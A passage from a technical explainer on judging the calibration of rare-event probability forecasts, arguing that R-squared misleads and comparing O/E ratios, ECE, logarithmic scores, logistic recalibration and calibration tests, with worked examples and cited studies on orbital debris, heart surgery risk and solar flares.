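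If an analyst forces the line through the origin, the usual formula for R-squared can give a negative number. Gneiting and Resin prove that R-squared lies between 0 and 1 if the fit minimises squared error over a set of functions that includes every constant. Lines of the form o = bf don't meet this condition, since the only constant they can produce across different forecasts is zero. R-squared is negative when the fitted line has a larger squared error than a horizontal line at the base rate.

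Software often avoids this by measuring the spread around zero instead of around the base rate. The standard regression function in the statistics language R does so whenever the user leaves out the intercept. The formula becomes

1 − Σ n(o − bf)² / Σ n o²

The new denominator is N(RES + ō²), which is larger than N × RES, so the same line gets a higher R-squared than under the usual formula. In the faulty-bin example the difference is small, 0.954 against 0.950, because ō² is less than a tenth of RES.

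The difference can be very large when the forecasts cover a narrow range. Suppose that three bins of equal size have forecasts of 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%, and observed frequencies of 0.52%, 0.50% and 0.48%, so the event happened slightly less often where the forecasts were higher. The line through the origin has a slope of 0.97, and the software would print an R-squared of 0.96, which both look excellent. The R-squared of the same line measured around the base rate is −34. The ordinary weighted line has a slope of −0.2 and an R-squared of 1, because the three points lie exactly on it.

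## When does R-squared mislead about calibration?

R-squared can be close to 1 when the forecasts are badly wrong and low when they are calibrated. Forecaster B, who doubles all of A's probabilities, has an R-squared of exactly 1.

| B's forecast | Forecasts | Events expected | Events observed | Shortfall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 80,000 | 160 | 80 | 6.3 |
| 2% | 15,000 | 300 | 150 | 8.7 |
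| 10% | 4,000 | 400 | 200 | 10.5 |
| 40% | 800 | 320 | 160 | 11.5 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 14.1 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,340 | 670 | |

Chance can't explain any of these misses. B's Brier skill is −0.007, so its forecasts do slightly worse than always forecasting the base rate. B's points have no scatter, and the slope part of REL equals RES, so the two cancel. The skill is then minus the bias part of REL divided by UNC, or −0.000045 / 0.006655.

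The same thing happens to any calibrated forecaster who doubles every probability, provided that none of the original forecasts exceeds 50%. If an event has probability p and the forecast is 2p, the expected squared error is

(2p − p)² + p(1 − p) = p

Averaged over all cases, this is ō. The base-rate forecaster scores ō(1 − ō), so

skill = 1 − ō / (ō(1 − ō)) = −ō/(1 − ō)

For B this is −0.0067/0.9933, or −0.007 again. The formula doesn't contain RES, so a forecaster who discriminated much better than A would also lose all skill by doubling. A forecast of 2p is as far from p as a forecast of zero, so B's Brier score of 0.0067 equals that of someone who always forecasts zero. In ratio terms, halving every forecast is just as large an error, but it left A with a skill of 0.078.

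Some forecasters may double their probabilities on purpose. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists who specialise in checking forecasts, says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when missing it has serious consequences, as with fog at airports. But anyone acting on B's 80% forecasts should know that the event follows only 40% of the time, and an R-squared of 1 doesn't show this.

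Mielke, Berry and colleagues (1997) made the same point with forecasts of quantities in *Artificial Skill and Validation in Meteorological Forecasting*. If the outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the predictions are 52, 54, 56 and so on, R-squared is 1, but they call the model useless.

### Forecaster C and the lowest bin

Forecaster C's only error is in the lowest bin, where it forecasts a probability of 0.01% instead of 0.1%. It expects 8 events in that bin but 80 occur, a difference of about 25 standard errors. Those 80 events are 12% of all events.

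| Fit to C's data | R-squared | Slope | Intercept (percentage points) | O/E ratio in the lowest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by n | 0.9999 | 0.994 | 0.076 | 10 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.9988 | 0.974 | 0.089 | 10 |
| Bins below 10% merged | 1.0000 | 0.997 | 0.074 | 1.2 |
| Lowest forecasts changed to exactly 0% | 0.9998 | 0.993 | 0.084 | infinite |

R-squared is so high because the two highest bins dominate it. C's forecasts in the lowest bin are 0.09 percentage points too low, which is very little compared with frequencies of 20% and 40%. The regression line also shifts up slightly, which removes most of that error from the residuals. Even if C had forecast a probability of zero for all 80,000 cases in the lowest bin, R-squared would have been 0.9998.

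Inverse-variance weights do not solve the problem. They give the lowest bin 98% of the total weight, yet R-squared falls only to 0.9988, because the heavy weight pulls the line almost onto that bin's point. (These weights use the true frequencies, but C's forecasts give the same R-squared.) At a forecast of 0.01%, the line is at 0.099% and the observed frequency is 0.1%. A bin with enough weight to pull the line to its point will look well fitted however far that point is from the diagonal.

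Merging bins makes the error harder to see. With ten equal-width bins, all of C's forecasts below 10% fall in one bin, which has 358 expected events and 430 observed. The tenfold error becomes an O/E ratio of 1.2, R-squared rises to 0.999999, and on a diagram 10 centimetres wide the bin's point is 0.07 millimetres above the diagonal.

### A low R-squared from calibrated forecasts

A calibrated forecaster can have a low R-squared if the forecasts cover a narrow range. Suppose a forecaster assigns each of the probabilities 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.7%, 0.8% and 0.9% to 2,000 cases, and all five are exactly right. The expected numbers of events are 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. The standard error of each observed frequency is about 0.19 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between neighbouring forecasts, so the points will scatter widely around the diagonal.

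*Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (2012) gives a formula for a straight-line relation whose slope b is known exactly:

R² = b²v / (b²v + s)

Here v is the variance of the predictor and s is the variance of the noise around the line. As v shrinks toward 0, so does R-squared, even if the relation and the accuracy of the predictions stay the same. In the example, b is 1, v is 2 millionths and s is about 3.5 millionths, so R-squared is 0.37.

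A line fitted to only five points also fits some of the noise, which raises R-squared. On average, the line then reproduces a spread of 5v + s out of a total of 5v + 4s, a ratio of 13.5/23.9, or about 0.56. For example, if the bins had 9, 13, 17, 12 and 19 events, each bin would be within about one standard error of its forecast. The slope would be 0.95, and R-squared would be 0.56.

R-squared would vary widely across repeated data sets from the same perfectly calibrated forecaster. If the chance errors are roughly normal, it would be below 0.2 about one time in five and above 0.9 about 7% of the time. A typical value of 0.95 would require about 39,000 forecasts in each bin instead of 2,000.

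If forecaster A also made 10,000 forecasts, in the usual proportions, we would expect 67 events, close to the 70 here, but R-squared would be much higher, about 0.96, because A's probabilities range from 0.1% to 40%. Both forecasters are calibrated, and R-squared differs because A's cases vary more in risk. A doctor forecasting for a group of similar patients may be unable to give a wider range of probabilities.

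University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* shows this effect in a simulation that illustrates a criticism by the statistician Cosma Shalizi. It generates two sets of 100 points from the same line with the same noise. R-squared is 0.94 when the predictor runs from 1 to 10 and 0.15 when it runs from 1 to 2, but the mean squared error is 0.65 both times.

### Satellite collisions

R-squared can vary little between methods that differ greatly in calibration. *Beyond the Cube* (Medhin and Servadio, 2026) shows this for methods that estimate the probability that two pieces of orbital debris collide. Simulations of debris over many decades involve too many pairs to check them all, so the standard cube method divides space into cells and calculates a collision probability only for pairs in the same cell. Two nearby objects on opposite sides of a cell boundary get a probability of exactly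 zero.

Medhin and Servadio's Double Cube adds a second grid, shifted by half a cell, to catch such pairs. Both methods calculate the probability from the objects' sizes and relative speed and ignore the distance between them within the cell. Medhin and Servadio therefore also tried three corrections that lower the probability for pairs further apart than the average for two random points in a cell. The first divides the probability by the ratio of the pair's distance to that average, the second divides it by the square of that ratio, and the third uses a normal approximation to the distribution of distances.

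They compared the five methods in a simulated box where 200 objects converge, with 16,000 runs for the cube and 8,000 for the Double Cube. Every half second each method gave its probabilities, and a detailed physical simulation then determined which pairs collided. Medhin and Servadio sorted the pairs into logarithmically spaced bins and fitted

log P = m log o + log A

where P is a bin's mean predicted probability and o its observed frequency. With perfect calibration, m and A are both 1. The last column below is calculated from their fitted lines, at an observed frequency of 5 in a million.

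| Method | Slope m | Intercept A | R-squared | Predicted / observed at 5 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1.131 | 4.839 | 0.9847 | 0.97 |
| Double Cube, uncorrected | 1.100 | 4.633 | 0.9864 | 1.37 |
| Double Cube, divided by the ratio | 0.997 | 1.211 | 0.9901 | 1.25 |
| Double Cube, divided by the squared ratio | 0.943 | 0.595 | 0.9903 | 1.19 |
| Double Cube, normal correction | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.9901 | 1.24 |

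The intercepts differ by a factor of eight, but every R-squared is between 0.984 and 0.991. The method with the highest R-squared, 0.9903, has an intercept of 0.595. The method that Medhin and Servadio judge best calibrated is the only one with both m and A within 3% of 1, but it has the same R-squared as a method whose intercept is 21% too high.

Medhin and Servadio use R-squared appropriately. They report it as "a check on the regression model rather than as a performance measure", because m and A mean little unless the relation is straight on these axes. Their R-squared can't be compared with the R-squared of a weighted line on ordinary axes. In one of the University of Virginia Library's simulations, taking logarithms made the data fit the regression assumptions better but lowered R-squared from 0.061 to 0.054.

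Their line is fitted with the prediction on the vertical axis, the reverse of the usual diagram, so a slope above 1 means the predictions are too spread out. Swapping the two variables doesn't change R-squared, but it changes the slope from m to R-squared divided by m, which is 0.87 for the cube.

The intercept can also mislead because, as in any logarithmic fit to a rare event, it is an extrapolation. Here it extends over several powers of ten, so a small change in the slope moves it a long way. Medhin and Servadio warn that neither uncorrected method's intercept can be read as a bias factor. At the frequencies that matter, the cube's line is much closer to perfect calibration than its intercept suggests. For example, the cube's formula gives two objects with radii of 100 metres and a relative speed of 10 kilometres per second a probability of about 5 in a million. At that frequency its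 line is only 3% from perfect calibration, closer than any other method's. The cube also has the lowest average calibration error in the study.

That is not a reason to prefer the cube, because its ratio of predicted to observed rises from 0.72 at 5 in 10 million to 1.32 at 5 in 100,000, while the normal correction's ratio stays between 1.18 and 1.29. Dividing all the normal correction's predictions by about 1.2 would largely fix its calibration, but no single factor would fix the cube's.

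The cube's R-squared of 0.985 also omits its worst errors, because pairs with a predicted probability of zero can't enter a logarithmic fit. The cube gave a probability of zero to pairs that accounted for 7.09% of all collisions, compared with 0.55% for the Double Cube.

### Risk scores for heart surgery

Doctors have used R-squared to check the curves they fit to calibration plots. Gatti, Fiore and colleagues (2025), in *Changing performance of surgical risk scores according to the endpoint*, used data on 1,014 operations at five European centres to test six scores that predict death after surgery for infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining or valves. They checked each score against five definitions of early death, from death within 30 days (10.0% of operations) to death within a year (23.8%).

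They first fitted a straight line to each plot and called the calibration acceptable if the slope was between 0.7 and 1.3 and the intercept between −0.1 and 0.1. They then fitted a sixth-order polynomial in the predicted risk, forced through the origin. For both fits, they took an R-squared above 0.7 to mean that the line or curve fitted the points well.

Such a flexible curve makes R-squared almost meaningless. A sixth-order polynomial through the origin has six coefficients, so it can pass exactly through any six points with different predicted risks above zero. A, B and C have five points each, so all three would get an R-squared of 1, as would any other forecaster with five bins. With more points, an exact fit is no longer guaranteed, but R-squared can still be high by chance. If the intercept is free, a sixth-order curve fitted to ten points of pure noise has an average R-squared of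 0.67, and the value exceeds 0.7 about half the time. Forcing the curve through the origin makes it somewhat less flexible.

For the straight line, the threshold of 0.7 did screen out 13 of the 30 combinations of score and definition of death, and Gatti and colleagues gave no verdict on these because the line fitted badly. The line and the curve led to different verdicts in six of the other 17. Judged by the line, the APORTEI score had poor calibration for 30-day deaths and acceptable calibration for one-year deaths, while the curve gave the opposite verdicts. Only the AEPEI II score had acceptable calibration under both methods for every definition.

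Their limits on the slope and intercept are also too loose for a rare event. An intercept of 0.1 is as large as the 30-day death rate in their data and 15 times A's base rate. If A added 9 percentage points to every forecast, the slope would be 1, the intercept −0.09 and R-squared 1. The forecasts would pass despite implying 9,670 events when 670 happened, and C would pass too.

### What a high R-squared supports

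A high R-squared does indicate that the observed frequencies are close to a straight-line function of the forecasts. An analyst can then replace each forecast f with a + bf and remove most of the calibration error without a new model. Halving every forecast from B gives A's forecasts and raises the skill from −0.007 to 0.107. The predictions that Mielke and colleagues called useless can also be corrected this way, since subtracting 50 from each and halving the result gives every outcome exactly.

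The same correction works surprisingly well for C. It raises the 0.01% forecast to 0.085%, which lowers the O/E ratio in the lowest bin from 10 to 1.17. The other four forecasts change by at most 7% of their value.

A correction can make some forecasts worse even when R-squared is high. In the example where only A's 40% forecasts were wrong, R-squared was 0.951, but after the correction the 80,000 accurate forecasts of 0.1% would imply about 132 events instead of the 80 that happened. The relation may also be curved. In another of the University of Virginia Library's simulations, the outcome grows with the square of the predictor, and a straight line still has an R-squared of 0.85. The analyst should look at the points before correcting anything and, for a rare event, plot the low ones on logarithmic axes.

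The correction also needs testing on new data. Gneiting and Resin point out that a least-squares line with an intercept always has zero average error on the data used to fit it, so overall bias can show up only in new cases.

*Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* examined a small sample of American forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns, made one to ten days ahead. For forecasts more than about four days ahead, actual skill was considerably lower than the potential skill measured by the squared correlation, mainly because the model kept predicting features that were unpredictable that far ahead. This error resembles a slope below 1, and shrinking the forecasts towards the average would reduce it. Murphy later concluded that correlation and R-squared alone do not justify firm judgements about forecasting performance.

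Medical researchers make such repairs routinely. *Development and validation of resource-driven risk prediction models* tested three models of kidney disease risk in type 2 diabetes on patients whose data had not been used to build them. The calibration slope, calculated on the models' internal risk scale, was 1.02 to 1.03, so the predicted differences in risk between patients were about right. But the predicted risks were too high, with an O/E ratio of about 0.80 at five years. The researchers kept the models but replaced their overall five-year survival rate with one estimated from the new patients, which brought the O/E ratios close to 1. In the tenth of patients at highest risk, this reduced one model's overestimate from more than 8 percentage points to about 2.

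## What should be reported beside or instead of R-squared?

The researchers who tested the kidney models needed the O/E ratio to see that the predicted risks were too high, because the calibration slope was close to 1. The ratio divides the number of events by the sum of the forecast probabilities:

O/E = Σ y / Σ p

The observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio is 1 for forecaster A, 670/1,340 = 0.5 for B and 670/598 = 1.12 for C. R-squared is exactly 1 for B despite its error, but the O/E ratio shows that B predicted twice as many events as occurred.

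The standard error of the 670 events is about 24, so a 95% interval for C's ratio runs from 1.04 to 1.20. C's forecasts are clearly too low overall, but a 12% gap doesn't show that 80,000 of them are ten times too low. The ratios in the individual bins do show this, since the ratio is 10 in C's lowest bin (95% interval 7.9 to 12.4) and 1 in the other four.

Errors that cancel don't show up in the overall O/E ratio. The forecaster who gave 0.2% where the event rate was 0.1%, and 3% where it was 5%, has an overall ratio of exactly 1, although the ratios in the two bins are 0.5 and 1.67. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The overall ratio was 1.01, but the predicted risks above 20% were too high.

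### R-squared around the diagonal

The calibration R-squared measures distances from a fitted line. An analyst who wants to keep the R-squared scale can measure them from the diagonal instead:

1 − Σ n(o − f)² / Σ n(o − ō)² = 1 − REL/RES

From the three-part split of REL, this measure equals the ordinary R-squared minus the bias and slope parts of REL, each divided by RES, so it can never be higher than the ordinary R-squared. It is 1 for A. For B, subtracting 0.06 for bias and 1 for slope leaves −0.06. A negative value means the forecasts score worse than always forecasting the base rate. The measure also equals the Brier skill divided by the skill the same forecasts would have after perfect recalibration. For B, this ratio is −0.007/0.107.

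C gets 0.999 because REL squares the difference between 0.01% and 0.1%, and the result is negligible compared with the spread of the observed frequencies. The value would still be 0.999 if C had predicted exactly 0% for all 80,000 cases.

A low value doesn't prove bad calibration either, because RES is in the denominator. For the calibrated forecaster whose probabilities ran only from 0.5% to 0.9%, it is 0.56, the same as the ordinary R-squared.

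### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers usually report the expected calibration error, or ECE, which is the average distance of the bins from the diagonal:

ECE = (1/N) Σ n|f − o|

It is 0 for A, 0.67 percentage points for B and 0.07 points for C. Because it doesn't square the distances, C's error is about a ninth of B's, compared with about a thousandth under REL. B's 0.67 points can look tiny without the base rate, which is also 0.67%. Dividing by the base rate helps, and gives 100% for B and 11% for C.

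Even calibrated forecasts have a positive ECE, because chance moves the points off the diagonal and absolute distances can't cancel. If A made another 100,000 forecasts in the same proportions, the ECE would average about 0.04 points, more than half of C's value. With 1,000 forecasts it would average about 0.43 points. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists as one of the measure's shortcomings that the ECE falls as the data set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. An analyst should therefore compare an ECE with the values from simulated calibrated forecasts, using the same resampling as for consistency bars.

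The ECE can also be low when a forecaster gives zero probability to events that happen. In the debris study, the cube method had the lowest ECE of the five methods, although it gave zero probability to the pairs behind 7% of the collisions. Medhin and Servadio therefore report a separate "blindness rate", the share of events that had a forecast of exactly zero. If A had given 0% to 47,000 of the cases in the lowest bin, it would have ruled out 47 events that happened, or 7% of the total. The ECE would still be 0.047 points, about what chance alone produces.

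In *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting*, Kurki, Cabrera and Karanko (2025) evaluated forecasts of rain up to four hours ahead and gave each of 20 bins the same weight. They reasoned that weighting by the number of forecasts would emphasise the dry cases, because rain is rare. Equal weights make sense if the high forecasts matter most, but they make an error like C's even harder to see. With equal weights on the five bins, B's ECE rises to 13.2 points and C's falls to 0.018. Chance also has more influence, because the bin of 200 forecasts now counts as much as the bin of 80,000. A calibrated forecaster's ECE would average about 0.85 points.

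*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) defines the ECE with another set of weights, the bin widths. A reported ECE means little unless the analyst states the bins and the weights.

### Squared error and the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score of a forecast is −ln p if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. Lower is better, and the unit is the nat. Compared with forecasting the observed frequency, a bin's miscalibration adds

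n [o ln(o/f) + (1 − o) ln((1 − o)/(1 − f))]

to the total. Over all 100,000 forecasts, this comes to 288 nats for B and 112 for C, a ratio of 2.6. In REL, B's miscalibration costs about 1,170 times as much as C's.

Jewson argues that the Brier score tolerates very small forecasts because it uses differences, whereas people tend to judge small probabilities by their ratio. Dimitriadis and colleagues, in a later paper on graphics for comparing forecasts, explain this more precisely in terms of decisions. Suppose someone takes precautions whenever the forecast is above some threshold. Every proper score, meaning one on which a forecaster does best on average by giving the true probability, is a weighted combination of the losses at all thresholds between 0 and 1. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, whereas the logarithmic score weights a threshold θ in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)),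 so low thresholds count for much more.

C's forecast of 0.01% instead of 0.1% changes the decision only for thresholds between those two values. That interval is 0.09% of the scale, so the change barely affects the Brier score. The logarithmic score gives the interval about as much weight as the one from 0.1% to 1%.

For rare events, the logarithmic score also penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the true probability is 0.1%, forecasting 0.01% adds more than five times as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 0.19%, although both forecasts have the same expected Brier score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) notes that the Brier score can still be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.

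Chance affects REL more than it affects the logarithmic score. If A made a new set of forecasts in the same proportions, chance would give it an average REL of 0.0000046, seven times C's entire miscalibration of 0.00000065. Chance adds about half a nat per bin to the logarithmic score, or 2.5 nats in total, far less than C's 112 nats.

However, a single event with a forecast of zero makes the logarithmic score infinite. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than those of a method from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but their logarithmic score was infinite, while the Dublin method's was 0.587. Some statisticians consider such a penalty unacceptable. An analyst can replace zeros with a small floor, but the score then depends partly on the floor. Each event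 forecast at zero adds 11.5 nats to the total with a floor of 0.001% and 13.8 with a floor of 0.0001%. It is better to report the number of such events and the floor alongside the score.

### MCB, DSC and UNC

The CORP method, which lets an algorithm choose the bins, also splits any proper score into three parts. It needs the mean score of the original forecasts (S), of the forecasts after CORP recalibration (S_C), and of a constant base-rate forecast (S_R). Then

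MCB = S − S_C

DSC = S_R − S_C

UNC = S_R

and S = MCB − DSC + UNC. MCB is the cost of miscalibration and DSC is the value of discrimination. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that neither can be negative, and that with the Brier score they equal REL and RES if the observed frequencies never fall as the forecast rises. For the calibrated forecaster with the narrow range, whose bins had 9, 13, 17, 12 and 19 events, CORP pools the third and fourth bins, and MCB is 45% lower than REL. Most of that difference is chance variation that REL had counted as miscalibration.

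Gneiting and Resin use the formula (DSC − MCB)/UNC for both R-squared and the skill score. It also works with other proper scores, which makes it a general R-squared.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCB, Brier score | 0 | 0.000756 | 0.00000065 |
| DSC, Brier score | 0.000711 | 0.000711 | 0.000711 |
| General R-squared, Brier score | 0.107 | −0.007 | 0.107 |
| MCB, logarithmic score (nats in total) | 0 | 288 | 112 |
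| DSC, logarithmic score (nats in total) | 1,220 | 1,220 | 1,220 |
| General R-squared, logarithmic score | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

By the Brier score, B is slightly worse than a constant forecast of 0.67%, but by the logarithmic score it keeps about three quarters of A's skill, because its forecasts still separate the risky cases from the safe ones even though they are all twice as high as they should be. Someone who acts at thresholds around 50% would be right to avoid B's forecasts, while someone who acts at 0.5% might find them useful.

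The general R-squared can't replace a measure of calibration, because it is only 0.107 or 0.30 for A even though A is perfectly calibrated. Its MCB component measures miscalibration. Under squared error, Gneiting and Resin often prefer the square root of MCB, because it is on the same scale as the forecasts. This square root is 2.7 points for B and 0.08 points for C. With few events, MCB is too high on average because CORP fits its curve to the same outcomes it scores.

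### Logistic recalibration

The weighted line relates the observed frequency to the forecast itself. Logistic recalibration uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits

log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the forecast

to the individual outcomes by maximum likelihood, so the analyst doesn't need bins. Bins without events cause no trouble, as they did for the line on logarithmic axes. As with the weighted line, calibrated forecasts have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, apart from chance.

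For rare events, log-odds are almost the same as logarithms of probability, so low forecasts have a real influence on the fit. The slope of this fit is 0.90 for B and 0.76 for C, with standard errors of about 0.02. On the same data, the ordinary weighted line for C has a slope of 0.994.

The intercepts are −1.13 for B and −0.64 for C, but they apply to a forecast of 50%, where the log-odds are zero, and few forecasts of a rare event are near that. Medical statisticians therefore often fix β at 1 and estimate α alone, which they call calibration-in-the-large. It is −0.87 for B and 0.13 for C. A negative value means the forecasts are too high overall, and a positive value means they are too low.

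Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, argue that the slope alone doesn't measure calibration. They trace the slope to a 1958 paper by David Cox, who called it a measure of "spread". In one of their examples, an equation predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure in the clinic and at home, with a slope of 1.015. When they added 30 mmHg to every prediction, all the predictions became too high, but the slope didn't change. The equivalent for probabilities is to double the odds of every forecast. If A did this, its forecasts would imply 1,219 events instead of 670, but β would still be exactly 1.

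Stevens and Poppe also looked at a model for deep vein thrombosis that other researchers had tested on each of 12 data sets. Across them, the calibration slope had a correlation of 0.95 with a measure of discrimination and 0.016 with the ratio of expected to observed events. Of 33 medical papers from 2016 and 2017 that reported a calibration slope, 17 used it as their only measure of calibration. Riley and colleagues give one example of a poor slope with a good observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio and one of the reverse. The heart attack model had a slope of 0.72 and an O/E ratio of 1.01, while a model of breast cancer recurrence had a slope of 1.10 and an O/E ratio of 1.27.

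Even the slope and intercept together can miss a curved error. C's forecasts of 40% and 1% were both right, but its fitted curve gives 28% and 1.6% for them. Correcting C's forecasts with this curve would remove 64 of the 112 nats of miscalibration but make accurate forecasts worse.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) give a more extreme example in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*. They fitted a model of low birth weight to 188 births, 58 of them with low birth weight, and deliberately left out two interactions between the predictors. The recalibration line lay on the diagonal, with an intercept of about 0 and a slope of about 1, but a smoothed curve through the outcomes ran above the diagonal in places and below it in others. Adding the interactions brought the curve back to the diagonal.

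The straight line had to have intercept 0 and slope 1, because recalibrating a maximum-likelihood logistic regression on the data used to fit it always gives those values. The example is therefore a good reason to distrust this check on the data used to build a model, but weaker evidence about using it on forecasts from elsewhere. With 58 events, part of the wave may also have been chance, and the paper's most sensitive general tests did not reject the model.

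### Plots of cumulative differences

The cumulative plot adds up outcome minus forecast, from the lowest forecast to the highest, without bins or a fitted curve. B's plot falls steadily to −0.67 points, and C's rises by 0.07 points over the first 80% of the cases and then stays flat.

Even calibrated forecasts produce a wandering curve. Tygert adds a triangle at the origin to show the scale of this wandering. Its height is

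σ = √(Σ p(1 − p)) / N

which is the standard error of the curve's final point if the forecasts are calibrated. Tygert warns that random walks often seem to drift for short stretches, so only long, steep slopes are trustworthy evidence of miscalibration.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues turn the plot into two numbers, the curve's largest distance from zero and its range from lowest to highest point. The range equals the largest total miscalibration over any run of neighbouring forecasts, so errors in different places can't cancel. For the forecaster with an overall O/E ratio of 1, the range is 0.08 points. Neither number depends on a choice of bins, which means that nobody can improve the result by changing them. For calibrated forecasts the largest distance averages about 1.25σ and the range about 1.6σ. (If many forecasts are tied, as A's are, the analyst should read the curve only at the end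 of each tied group, because the order within a group is arbitrary.)

The largest distance is 21σ for B and 3.1σ for C. Calibrated forecasts would reach 3.1σ only about 0.3% of the time, so the plot reveals C's miscalibration. But C's lowest bin alone was 25 standard errors from its forecast. The largest distance is less sensitive because σ includes the chance variation of all the higher forecasts, which produce most of the events.

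The curve can hide an error in a small group of forecasts. When only 50 of A's 200 forecasts of 40% came true, the curve fell by 0.03 percentage points at the far right, or 1.2σ, which is typical of calibrated forecasts. Yet the observed rate in that bin was more than four standard errors below the forecast.

### Tests of calibration when events are few

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, the usual one in medical research, adds up the squared misses of the bins in standard errors:

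Σ (O − E)² / (n f(1 − f))

Here O and E are the observed and expected numbers of events in a bin. If the forecasts are calibrated and were not fitted to the same data, and each bin has enough expected events, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per bin. With five bins, it exceeds 11.1 only 5% of the time. For a model fitted to the same data, there are by convention two fewer degrees of freedom. B's sum is 561 and C's is 648, so the test easily detects miscalibration in both. C's sum is larger because its error in the lowest bin is large relative to the chance variation there.

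The test becomes unreliable when there are few events. In the data set of 1,000 forecasts, C's lowest bin has 800 cases and 0.08 expected events. One event there adds 10.6 to the sum, nearly enough to reject the forecasts, although this would happen 8% of the time if the forecasts were right. An exact binomial test would avoid such false alarms, but it would need two events to reject at the 5% level. At the true frequency of 0.1%, two or more events occur only 19% of the time, so the test would miss a tenfold error in about four data sets out of five. B's errors are easier to detect because all its forecasts are wrong in the same direction, but a test of the total number of events would still reject B only about half the time.

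With very many events, a test has the opposite problem. If A's data set had 67,000 events, forecasts only 2% too high would miss by more than five standard errors, and the test would reject them even though they are accurate enough for almost any use. Riley and colleagues advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test because its result depends on the grouping and the sample size and doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

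Other tests don't use bins. Spiegelhalter's test subtracts each forecast p from its outcome, multiplies the difference by 1 − 2p, and divides the sum of these products by its standard error. The result is −14 for B and 3.8 for C. The likelihood-ratio test of α = 0 and β = 1 in logistic recalibration also rejects calibration for both B and C, but it can't detect a curved error that leaves the fitted line on the diagonal.

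Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared more than twenty such tests on data sets of 200 to 5,000 cases, with 10,000 simulations of each situation. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected correct models about as often as it should, but it detected faulty ones less often than several alternatives did. Spiegelhalter's test almost never rejected any model. The models were tested on the data used to fit them, and fitting removes part of the error, so these results don't transfer directly to forecasts from elsewhere. Even in the most skewed situation, half the probabilities were above 6%, much higher than those for an event like A's.

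When events are few, a test that fails to reject is weak evidence of calibration. A confidence interval for the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio is more useful because it shows the range of errors consistent with the data. With 7 events where 6.7 were expected, an exact interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.2, so the forecasts could be about double or half what they should be.

### What to report

| Measure | A | B | C | What it can miss |
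|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration R-squared | 1 | 1 | 0.9999 | Bias and a wrong slope |
| O/E ratio, overall | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | Errors that cancel |
| O/E ratio, lowest bin | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | Errors in other bins |
| R-squared around the diagonal | 1 | −0.06 | 0.999 | Errors in low forecasts |
| Expected calibration error (points) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.07 | Events forecast at zero; errors that cancel within a bin |
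| MCB, Brier score | 0 | 0.000756 | 0.00000065 | Errors in low forecasts |
| MCB, logarithmic score (nats) | 0 | 288 | 112 | Infinite if an event had a forecast of zero |
| Logistic slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.76 | The same error in all log-odds; curved errors |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | −0.87 | 0.13 | Errors that cancel |
| Largest cumulative difference (points) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.07 | Errors in a small group of cases |

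Riley and colleagues recommend a smoothed calibration curve with a confidence interval, together with the O/E ratio, the slope and calibration-in-the-large. They also want square plots with undistorted axes, because uneven spacing can hide miscalibration. For an event as rare as A's, ordinary axes hide it too, and the analyst needs a second plot on logarithmic axes. A short report for a rare event could contain the following:

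1. The number of forecasts and events, the rule for choosing bins, and the number of events that had a forecast of exactly zero.
2. The diagram on ordinary and on logarithmic axes, with consistency bars and the number of events in each bin.
3. The O/E ratio overall and in each bin, with confidence intervals that allow for dependence between cases.
4. The logistic slope and calibration-in-the-large, also with intervals.
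5. MCB and DSC under both the Brier and the logarithmic score.
6. If the weighted line appears at all, its slope and intercept next to its R-squared, with a note that R-squared describes only how straight the points are.

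## What do reliability diagrams of real rare-event forecasts show?

Published verifications of rare events seldom include everything on that list, but a reader can often calculate the missing figures from the counts. In the cases below, the lowest forecasts were too high for solar flares and on prediction markets, and too low for heavy rain, though an ordinary diagram barely shows these errors.

### Solar flares

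NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center issues the official US forecasts of solar flares, which are bursts of radiation from the Sun. For each of the next three days, it gives the probability of at least one flare of a given class. The strongest flares are X-class, followed by M-class. Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, checked 9,828 days of these forecasts. M-class flares occurred on 20.6% of those days and X-class flares on 2.6% (254 days).

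The one-day X-class forecasts take only 15 values: 1%, 2%, 5% and then mostly steps of five points up to 75%. Camporeale and Berger therefore plotted one point per value, without bins. The X-class forecasts tend to be too high at all three lead times, especially above 20%, where there are few days and the curves are jagged. The two-day curve crosses the diagonal several times. The M-class forecasts are better calibrated. Their one-day curve is close to the diagonal, but three days ahead, flares occurred only 60% of the time when the forecast was 80%.

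The diagram is hard to read at the low end, where most of the days are. Camporeale and Berger also turned the one-day forecasts into yes/no forecasts, counting 5% or more as a yes, which lets us calculate how often flares followed forecasts below 5%. The figures for all days are approximate because they come from rounded scores.

| Days | Forecast | Number of days | Days with an X-class flare | Observed frequency |
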